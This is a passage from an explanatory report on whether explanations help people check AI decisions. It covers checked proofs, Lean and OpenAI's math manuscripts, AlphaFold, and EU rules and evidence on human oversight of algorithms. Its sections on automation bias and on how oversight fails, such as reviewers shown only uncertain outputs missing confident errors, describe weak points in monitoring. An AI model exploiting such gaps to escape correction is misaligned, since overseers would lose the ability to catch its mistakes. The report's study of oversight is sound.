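An experiment used two unusual apartments to test whether people could spot a model's mistake. The model gave each bathroom a weight of $350,000 without accounting for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. One apartment, invented for the experiment, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the model's price. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two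 bathrooms, people without any model made the best estimates, and those who saw the weights made the worst. A repeat of the experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave similar results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people had so much to read that they overlooked the extra bathrooms. The other two experiments offer some evidence for this. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model and could then revise their estimates. Those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants read a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the harm from seeing the weights almost disappeared. The note is stronger evidence, because the experiment with early estimates also differed from the previous ones in other ways, such as a shorter training phase.

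### When the person is as good as the model

Other studies had found that explanations helped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people alone identified fake reviews 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. An explanation could raise people's scores just by getting them to agree with the model more often.

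Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer with a confidence figure. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review, sometimes supplied by experts. People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing just the confidence figure. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

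Suppose a caseworker must accept or reverse a model's recommendation on each of 100 claims. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 90% of the correct ones and 75% of the wrong ones.

| Correct recommendations | Right decisions without explanations | Right decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 64 + 10 = 74 | 72 + 5 = 77 |
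| 60 of 100 | 48 + 20 = 68 | 54 + 10 = 64 |

The second number in each sum represents the mistakes she catches, and explanations halve it in both rows. But explanations also raise her total when the model is good, so an agency that looked only at total accuracy would conclude that they had made her a better judge.

Showing evidence against the model's answer may help a little. In a pilot with 150 people, Bansal and colleagues found that misplaced trust increased less when the highlighting also marked words that counted against the answer. In their main study, showing the opposing evidence only when the model's confidence was low didn't significantly improve decisions compared with other kinds of explanation.

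### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

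Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more than whether the AI explained its answers. In one study, people classified photos of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The 2024 analysis suggests that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, experienced caseworkers would be better at judging when to overrule it than new ones, who seem to need explanations most.

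Most of those experiments tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This time, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

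Language models' explanations may be better than highlighted words. But the result could also come from the effect in the table above, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people most when it was better than they were. They report the link with explanations only for gains over people alone, not for gains over whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They also call the finding exploratory, because experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways from experiments without them.

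AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so its results probably apply more to models from a year or two ago than to the newest ones. It also found that crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, tended to gain less from AI than other participants. This suggests caution about the earlier experiments too, because the apartment study relied on crowdworkers.

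### Reading more than an explanation says

People can also draw false conclusions from a true explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease:

1. a chart of how important each input was to the model overall
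2. a map of how the prediction changed as two inputs varied
3. a counterfactual
4. the model itself, either a formula or a tree of yes-or-no questions

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it didn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, the importance chart might show that blood glucose mattered most, but it didn't show whether raising body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk, because it left out the direction of each factor's effect.

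Participants did fairly well on what the explanations showed. They were right 85% of the time about the map, 68% about the importance chart, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model itself. They were much worse at recognising what the explanations left open. Their best score on this was 39%, for the counterfactual, when random guessing among three answers would score 33%. The map and the chart, which participants understood best, were among the explanations they most often read too much into. One statement about the map was that its two inputs were the most influential of all, but Xuan and colleagues had picked them at random.

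People who read too much into an explanation also tended to be more confident than people who recognised its limits, though the difference was statistically clear only for the chart and the model itself. So asking a caseworker how sure she feels won't show whether she has misread an explanation.

Xuan and colleagues used simple models and could check every claim, so all four explanations were faithful. People can therefore over-read an explanation even when it is faithful. The loan applicant who earned more, as the bank suggested, and then cut her debt made the same mistake with a true counterfactual. The study tested people's conclusions but not decisions based on them, so it doesn't show how often over-reading causes a wrong decision. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating limits explicitly, and a line such as "this chart does not show whether a higher value raises or lowers your risk" might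 prevent some of these mistakes.

A dishonest organisation could exploit people's tendency to read too much into explanations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical bank that tells a woman she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller amount. The bank doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. The explanation is true, but if she thinks it is complete, she won't suspect discrimination.

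Martens and colleagues warn that an explanation can create an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they understand a model when they still don't. Hindsight can strengthen the illusion, because people who have read an explanation may think they could have predicted the output. Explanations can also make people trust a good model too little. In one example, a loan officer receives a technical list of twenty factors, can't make sense of it and ignores an accurate model. The paper argues from invented cases, so it shows how explanations could do harm but doesn't measure how often this happens.

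### Eight groups and twelve individuals

A group might notice when someone reads too much into an explanation, a mistake that one person would miss alone. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) studied 43 people without technical knowledge of AI, 31 in eight groups and 12 alone. They considered a system that Austria's employment agency had developed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work but never used. Participants could consult 36 printed sheets about the system's data, workings, use and background. They answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker and decided whether the agency should use the system.

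People working alone got about three of the four answers right on average, and people in groups about two. Several people working alone calculated Harald's exact score, but no group did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people working alone had 20 minutes and groups had 15, and more of those working alone had been to university. Everyone also received the explanations, so the study can't show how individuals or groups would have done without them.

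The groups differed a great deal. One consisted of five job trainers and colleagues who knew and trusted each other. All five answered every question correctly, though they guessed Harald's score from the rough weights. Another group of colleagues, all with degrees, couldn't work out his score because the exact weights were on a more detailed sheet. The explanations worked worst in the two groups made up mostly of job-seekers, the people the system would have affected most. They often gave up. One said she was "too stupid for that", and nobody in her group helped her past it.

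Discussion was more useful for judging the system itself. In one group, a social counsellor who had favoured the system read its weights and found that it scored men above women and counted caring duties only against women. After the counsellor told the others, three of the four members changed their votes from yes to no. In another group, members noticed that the system gave a woman with a degree who was looking for work in IT a 30% chance of getting a job, while it gave a man with only compulsory schooling a 52% chance.

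Discussion could also lead a group away from the evidence. Four retired volunteers read mostly about the data and paid little attention to the weights. Three had been against the system, but all four voted for it. One said they had not changed their mind and just wanted an overall solution, and another voted yes while leaning towards no. Schmude and colleagues think that someone assigned to argue the other side might have helped.

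Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor measure of what they had learned. After reading the sheets, 20 of the 43 gave the same rating as before, 12 gave a higher one and 11 a lower one. Yet some whose ratings hadn't risen said they now understood the system better. Schmude and colleagues think that people rated what they knew relative to how much there was to know, and that the sheets had shown them there was more to know than they had realized.

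*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2023), compared individuals with chatroom groups as they used an AI to judge how likely people were to commit another crime. According to Schmude and colleagues, working in a group made little difference to how well people understood the AI. Discussion could still help them examine its recommendations critically, and was more productive when they had information for and against a recommendation. Unlike the Austrian groups, which were deciding whether anyone should use an AI, these groups were using one to decide individual cases.

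### Where the fault could lie

Some of these failures came from bad explanations. The job-seekers found the text hard to read, and the group that couldn't calculate Harald's score needed a sheet it didn't have. But inaccuracy can't explain all the failures, because the apartment model's weights and the disease explanations were accurate. These accurate explanations may have left out what people most needed. For example, nobody told participants that the apartment model didn't account for the number of bathrooms per bedroom. An experiment could give half the participants that warning and test whether it helps them catch more mistakes without rejecting more good predictions.

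The trouble may also lie in how people use explanations. Schmude and colleagues describe an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people decided before they saw the AI's answer, had to ask for the answer, or had to wait for it. These measures improved decisions, though people disliked them. To test whether timing makes an explanation useful, researchers could give all participants the same explanation but randomly assign half to decide before seeing it.

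A more basic problem is that an explanation of how a model reached an answer doesn't show whether the answer is right. Whether people doubt the model's price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms may depend more on knowing that this layout is strange than on seeing the model's weights. Explanations might therefore add little to anyone's judgement of a single case, but they could still help people judge the model as a whole, as when the counsellor read the weights on gender or Caruana's team found the weight on asthma. They may also teach people something they can use later, which was the aim of the AlphaZero lessons.

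The housing agency could test these possibilities in one experiment. It would give caseworkers claims that senior caseworkers had already decided a second time, including some that the model got wrong. One group would see no explanation, another an ordinary explanation, and a third an explanation that also stated the model's known weaknesses. Half of each group would decide each claim before seeing the model's recommendation. The agency would count the mistakes that caseworkers caught separately from the correct recommendations they rejected. It would also check whether caseworkers could predict the model's decisions on new files.

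If only the explanations that stated weaknesses helped, the problem would be the ordinary explanations themselves. If ordinary explanations helped only caseworkers who had made their own decision first, the problem would be how people used them. If caseworkers who knew the rules, made their own decision first and could predict the model still caught no more mistakes than colleagues without an explanation, the agency would have good evidence that such explanations don't help people check individual claims.

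Even that result wouldn't settle what the agency owes a claimant. She knows her own income, so she may spot an error that no caseworker could. None of these experiments asked people to find a mistake in a decision about themselves. Researchers could test this by sending volunteers refusal letters based on their own details, with one detail changed, and comparing how many found the error with and without an explanation. If the explanations made no difference, that would weaken Vredenburgh's argument that people need them to get errors corrected. It would weaken Lazar's argument less, because that argument doesn't depend on people finding errors.

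## Whether a checked result counts as knowledge when nobody understands it

A caseworker has to look for a model's mistakes herself, because no program can tell her for certain whether a refusal was right. Mathematicians, by contrast, can have a program check every step of a proof, so they don't need to follow the proof to find its errors. This raises the question of whether anybody needs to follow it at all.

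### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map on which countries that share a border must differ in colour. Their strategy, which was almost a century old, was to assume that some maps need five colours and show that the smallest of these, the one with the fewest countries, can't exist. Any flat map contains a country with at most five neighbours. If that country has only three, merging it into one of them gives a smaller map, which needs only four colours. The country can then be restored in a colour that its neighbours don't use, so the original map needs only four colours too. The smallest counterexample therefore can't contain a country with three neighbours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he could also rule out countries with four and five neighbours, but his argument for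 five was wrong, as Percy Heawood discovered eleven years later.

Appel and Haken replaced the case of five neighbours with more than 1,800 arrangements of countries. They argued, largely by hand, that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of these arrangements. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that it couldn't contain any of them. Nobody has worked through the computer's part by hand.

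The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof, or look it over from beginning to end. Part of the evidence for the four-colour theorem was a report of a computer program's output, which is closer to a physicist's evidence than a mathematician's. Tymoczko imagined mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they accept his longest results on the words "Simon says". He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, even if there are better reasons to trust the computer.

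Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. Kempe's mistake supports Teller, because anyone could survey Kempe's argument and it was still wrong. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, adds that the computer only calculated faster than people and followed a strategy they had devised. Tymoczko still seems right that the theorem rests partly on trust. But the result of the physics article with 99 authors also rested partly on trust, and few people would deny that physicists knew it.

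### Referees who ran out of energy

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no way of packing equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, partly based on work by his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that they never would certify them, because they had run out of energy.

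The journal published the paper in 2005, but Hales had already started a project to write the whole proof in a formal language, which he thought might take twenty years. He and 21 colleagues finished in 2014, after a computer had checked, among other things, more than 23,000 inequalities in about 5,000 hours of processor time. The referees had been 99% certain of the original proof, but nobody could say what might be wrong with it. After 2014, a doubter could name specific things that might still be wrong: the checking program, the computer it ran on, or the formal statement of what Hales had proved.

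### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, that applies fixed rules of logic to each step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated axioms and definitions, unless the kernel or the computer has a fault. Sceptics can run the same file on another machine or write their own kernel, which makes Lean a better authority than Simon. Mathematicians can check the four-colour theorem this way too, because Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of it in 2005 using Coq, a similar program.

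The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalizing it writes "or" instead of "and", so that only one of the two numbers has to be prime. Lean will accept a very short proof, because any such number *n* is the sum of 2, which is prime, and *n* − 2. The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish Goldbach's conjecture.

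A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one and check the axioms the proof uses, which Lean can list. This is far less work than reading the proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has about 17 million lines, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, using definitions from a library that many mathematicians share. Anyone who has read those lines and trusts the kernel has good reason to believe the theorem. That seems enough for knowledge in the ordinary sense, even without any idea of why the theorem is true, and a computational reliabilist would certainly count it as knowledge.

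The length of a formal proof is also a poor measure of how hard its ideas are. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to a geometry problem took 1.2 million lines to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean.

### When the checked proof is not the written one

A Lean proof can be valid even when the argument in the accompanying paper is wrong, although a company that publishes the two together invites readers to assume that the code checks the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) includes an example using the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1, and told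 it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the resulting proof of the right theorem, but the argument on paper was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. At one point the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and uses a different calculation. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times.

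If a checked result counts as knowledge even when nobody understands it, mathematicians can know the theorem from a computer-checked proof that hardly anyone has read. They are trying to learn from a different proof, the one in the paper, which no computer has checked. A mistake in the paper wouldn't cast doubt on the theorem, but it could mislead people who want to reuse the paper's methods.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. People can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

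### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them from about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 families have a formal proof and 216 do not. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that some results without formal proofs may be flawed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI has promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

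A Lean proof may cover only part of a family's results. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 families on prominent problems and labels 19 as having a formalised main result. One of these is presented as a proof of the Mahler conjectures, about the volumes of convex shapes, but its Lean proof covers only symmetric shapes. Xie used AI to read the manuscripts and didn't run any of the Lean code, so the survey is a guide to what OpenAI supplied but can't confirm that the proofs work.

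OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a single wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The commentator thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Liu reports that a checking program built by his group found mistakes in all eleven manuscripts it examined. Some of those mistakes may be fixable in a line or two, so the finding doesn't refute all eleven manuscripts.

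Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the ones without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. That would help anyone who wants to use the model's record as a reason to trust its unformalised proofs, though they would also need to know how often the model had offered false proofs.

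Mathematicians have found many of the papers hard to learn from. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some were so bad he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted called the release the start of a process and said people needed time to understand the work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The group hasn't endorsed the findings, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out.

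If a manuscript has no formal proof and no independent expert has followed it, its claim may well be true, but it isn't yet knowledge on any of the views discussed here. The formalised results have a much stronger case for counting as knowledge, provided that someone outside the company runs the code and reads the statements.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston thought that the right starting question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than the usual one of how they prove theorems. He believed that the dispute over the four-colour theorem arose mainly because people who already knew it was true still wanted to understand why.

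As a young man, Thurston proved major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than others came to understand them. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the field, although plenty of interesting work remained. He came to think that his papers had given people theorems when they also wanted his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing how he thought about them, and many others joined in.

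AI could repeat his early mistake on a larger scale. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites studies that found AI-generated proofs tend to be verbose, dwell on local details and rely more on procedures and algebra than on geometric or structural insight. Xie's survey found many new devices in OpenAI's proofs, but no new theory on the scale of those that have reorganised whole fields. Liu thinks that people who understand an AI-assisted solution and explain it to others contribute more to human understanding than those who obtained it, and far more than those who built the tool.

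Understanding also has practical uses. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares AI-driven science to the move from workshops to factories, with researchers supervising a process they used to carry out. He argues that when people can follow a theory, they can find errors, form new hypotheses by analogy, connect different fields and recognise where the theory stops working. If nobody can follow the theories, scientists may need AI both to produce and to explain them, and he sees no obvious way out of that dependence. Heidari and Mohseni have a similar worry and insist that scientific understanding stay collective and human.

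Jeannot also warns that AI systems trained on the same data may have the same weaknesses and so miss each other's mistakes, and that later models are then trained on the results. Lean's kernel is a good defence against this because it isn't a trained model. But if one model writes the paper, the formal statement and the Lean proof, all three could contain the same misinterpretation of the problem. People should therefore read the formal statement even when they have no hope of reading the rest.

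The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett, writing in *Nature* in 2024, feared that AI would lead scientists to produce more and understand less. They described three illusions that could result, including the illusion of understanding that Martens and colleagues also warn about. Scientists may also think they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing when they are exploring only those that suit their AI tools. And they may think the tools are neutral, when the tools reflect their training data and the choices of the people who made them.

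A Lean proof attached to a paper could easily encourage the first illusion, since readers may feel they have followed an argument that the code doesn't contain. The second is a danger if mathematicians start to measure progress by how many listed problems a model can solve, because such a list doesn't include finding a good definition or a new question. Messeri and Crockett warned of these illusions but didn't measure how often they mislead scientists who use AI.

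### Using a result before anyone understands it

Waiting until somebody understands a checked result also delays other results that depend on it. Number theorists have proved many theorems that begin "If the Riemann Hypothesis is true", and a checked proof of the hypothesis would establish all their conclusions at once, even if nobody had read its 17 million lines. It would be strange to tell those mathematicians to keep treating the hypothesis as unproved until somebody found a more readable proof.

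Another example from 2026 is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians had long failed to find one of this size. Liu records that Alpöge and two colleagues, with help from Claude, announced one in August. A computer can confirm it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, and anyone who needs such a matrix can use it immediately. Four other mathematicians later analysed how it was built, so some understanding followed.

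The 18-page solution mentioned above disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked it and wrote an explanation, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says it has already inspired further work. Xie reports using a lemma from one of the October manuscripts to prove a stronger result than the manuscript did about how large certain electronic circuits must be. That proof is due in a separate paper. Somebody had to find the lemma and see what it could do, which requires only modest understanding, but more than a checker's verdict provides.

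According to one of the formalised manuscripts, computers could, in principle, multiply very large tables of numbers much faster than anyone has shown. Xie says the proof doesn't provide a method for doing this. To write faster software, engineers would have to extract a method from the proof or invent one, and either would probably require a good deal of understanding.

Researchers can build on a false result as easily as on a true one. Later in October OpenAI released a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that some problems are too hard for any program to solve quickly. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. A correct disproof would undermine many of their conclusions, and a faulty one could send researchers looking for fast methods that don't exist.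 The three withdrawn manuscripts are a small example, since two of them failed only because they had built on the other.

OpenAI has asked a group of outside experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to explain the disproof. The experts will get the credit for what they write, and the company says it won't seek academic credit for its model's discoveries. This may help because a mathematician might otherwise be reluctant to spend a year explaining a theorem that everyone already accepts. But it can't guarantee that anyone will find an explanation. Twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, four mathematicians found a simpler one, and it still needed a computer to work through 633 arrangements.

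### Protein structures

Biologists also rely on results reached by steps nobody can trace, but they can test those results by experiment. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain. In a 2020 competition, the organisers tested AlphaFold on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. DeepMind and its partners have since released more than 200 million predicted structures.

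No proof-checking kernel can show that a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold is correct, because the network doesn't derive it from axioms. The evidence comes from measurements of other proteins and from the confidence score AlphaFold gives each part of a structure. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues compared predictions with X-ray measurements. Many matched very closely, but some were wrong about the overall shape or the details even where the confidence score was very high. The team recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

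A formal proof covers every case of a theorem, but an experiment settles only one of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures and gives slightly more reason to trust the others. A biologist who needs to be sure about one protein therefore has to measure its structure. She can do this without understanding AlphaFold's neural network. She can also learn a lot from a correct structure, such as where a drug might attach, but AlphaFold's prediction doesn't include how the protein chain folds into that shape.

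Even a good measurement may not answer her question. X-ray studies usually require the protein to form a crystal, and its shape in a living cell may be slightly different. Formal statements have a similar problem, because people can check something very carefully and still find that it isn't quite what they meant to ask.

Jeannot regards AlphaFold as an instrument, because people chose the problem and set the terms on which it works. He is more worried about research in which AI agents propose the hypothesis, design the experiment and interpret the data, since fewer people would then look at the raw measurements. Biologists using AlphaFold still look at these measurements. If a predicted structure misleads a team designing a drug, the drug will probably fail to attach to the real protein, and the team will find out in the laboratory before any patient takes it.

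## What overseers can do when they cannot follow the reasoning

A team that tests a drug in the laboratory can catch a model's bad prediction before it harms a patient. A welfare agency usually has no such stage, so a claimant is the first person affected by its model's mistakes. Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring an official to be involved before the model's output affects a claimant.

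### What Article 14 expects

Human oversight is the power and ability of people to monitor, question, correct or stop an automated system. The current text of the AI Act's rule on it, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, puts the main duty on the vendor, who must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. For systems like the housing agency's, the rule applies from December 2027. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the vendor must enable overseers to:

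1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
2. stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output, a tendency known as automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

None of this requires an overseer to follow the reasoning behind an output. A caseworker who knows that the model does badly on irregular earnings can overrule it without knowing how it combines three hundred items. But she needs some grounds, and the article doesn't specify what would be enough. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive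 this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on vendors doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. Even if a vendor puts a warning on the screen, the agency still decides how many claims each caseworker must finish in a day. Regulators also have to decide how to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. Only a trial can show whether people press a stop button when they should, since a checklist just confirms that the button exists.

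### Why officials often can't do it

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made by a machine alone, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He found that these policies were based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but that most of the evidence suggested they cannot.

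London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain people the tool would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output. The experiments on apartment prices and book reviews showed that explanations don't reliably help either.

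Green thinks part of the problem is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. He also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider scores from COMPAS when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. There is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, but if it may, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain.

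Green argues that requiring human oversight also lets leaders and vendors take credit for an algorithm when it works and blame the employee using it when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "a horrible investigation", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

### Newer evidence on people who supervise algorithms

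An experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues supports Green. The 1,411 human resources and banking professionals who took part, in Italy and Germany, were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias in their hiring and lending decisions but didn't eliminate the influence of their own biases.

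How often officials disagree with a system is a poor measure of how well they supervise it. In one study covered by the review *Man and machine* (2026), judges followed a pretrial tool's recommendations 70% of the time. A judge who overrules the tool in a random 30% of cases has the same disagreement rate as one who overrules it in 30% of cases and only when it is wrong. The review also cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm.

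A trial in an American county's child protection service is the best reason to think that oversight can work. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied teams of about five social workers who had minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random part of the sample of 4,681, teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the teams investigated about as many families overall.

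The teams didn't simply follow the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they couldn't test this directly because it was legally and practically impossible to let the algorithm decide alone. The social workers also had two advantages that many overseers lack. They knew what the caller had just alleged, which was information the algorithm didn't have, and they knew what kind of information the score used. The trial shows that people can use advice well when they have information the system lacks, but not that they could supervise a system that has all the information they have.

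*Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and noticed that the summary described "something completely different". She could catch the mistake because she had the original assessment. If she had missed it, a client might have received the wrong care plan. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so there is still little evidence about how often officials catch such mistakes at work.

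### Asking institutions for evidence first

Green wants agencies to stop treating the presence of people in decisions as a safeguard until someone has shown that it works, though he doesn't want to remove them. An agency would first have to justify in writing any use of an algorithm in a decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. In the rest, the algorithm would have a smaller role when the decision called for more discretion or the evidence for the algorithm was weaker. If the plan relied on human oversight, the agency would test that oversight in experiments, preferably with lay people first and then with practitioners, and would keep monitoring the overseers' overrides after the launch.

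The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Councillors can't follow a neural network any better than caseworkers can, so they would depend on the agency's evidence. But their question would be more manageable, because a council can take months to decide what checks a system must pass, while a caseworker has to decide whether one output is right, often within minutes.

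### Checks that don't depend on following the reasoning

Independent bodies can test a system on cases whose answers they know, without relying on the vendor's figures. If testers check 300 random decisions and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. An agency that decides 10,000 claims a year could still make almost a hundred errors. Testing also fails if the testers have no reliable answers to compare with, or see an unrepresentative selection of cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the agency sends them only the claims its model marks as uncertain, they will never see its confident mistakes.

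Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Suppose an agency has to place 500 families in large enough flats, and many of the families have quarrelled with one another and can't share a building. A computer might search for hours for an arrangement that works, but a clerk with a list of the requirements can check a finished one in a day or two. Proof checkers rely on the same difference. But the clerk can only check the requirements on the list. If nobody wrote down that a tenant in a wheelchair needs a lift, an arrangement that puts her on the fourth floor of a building without one can still pass.

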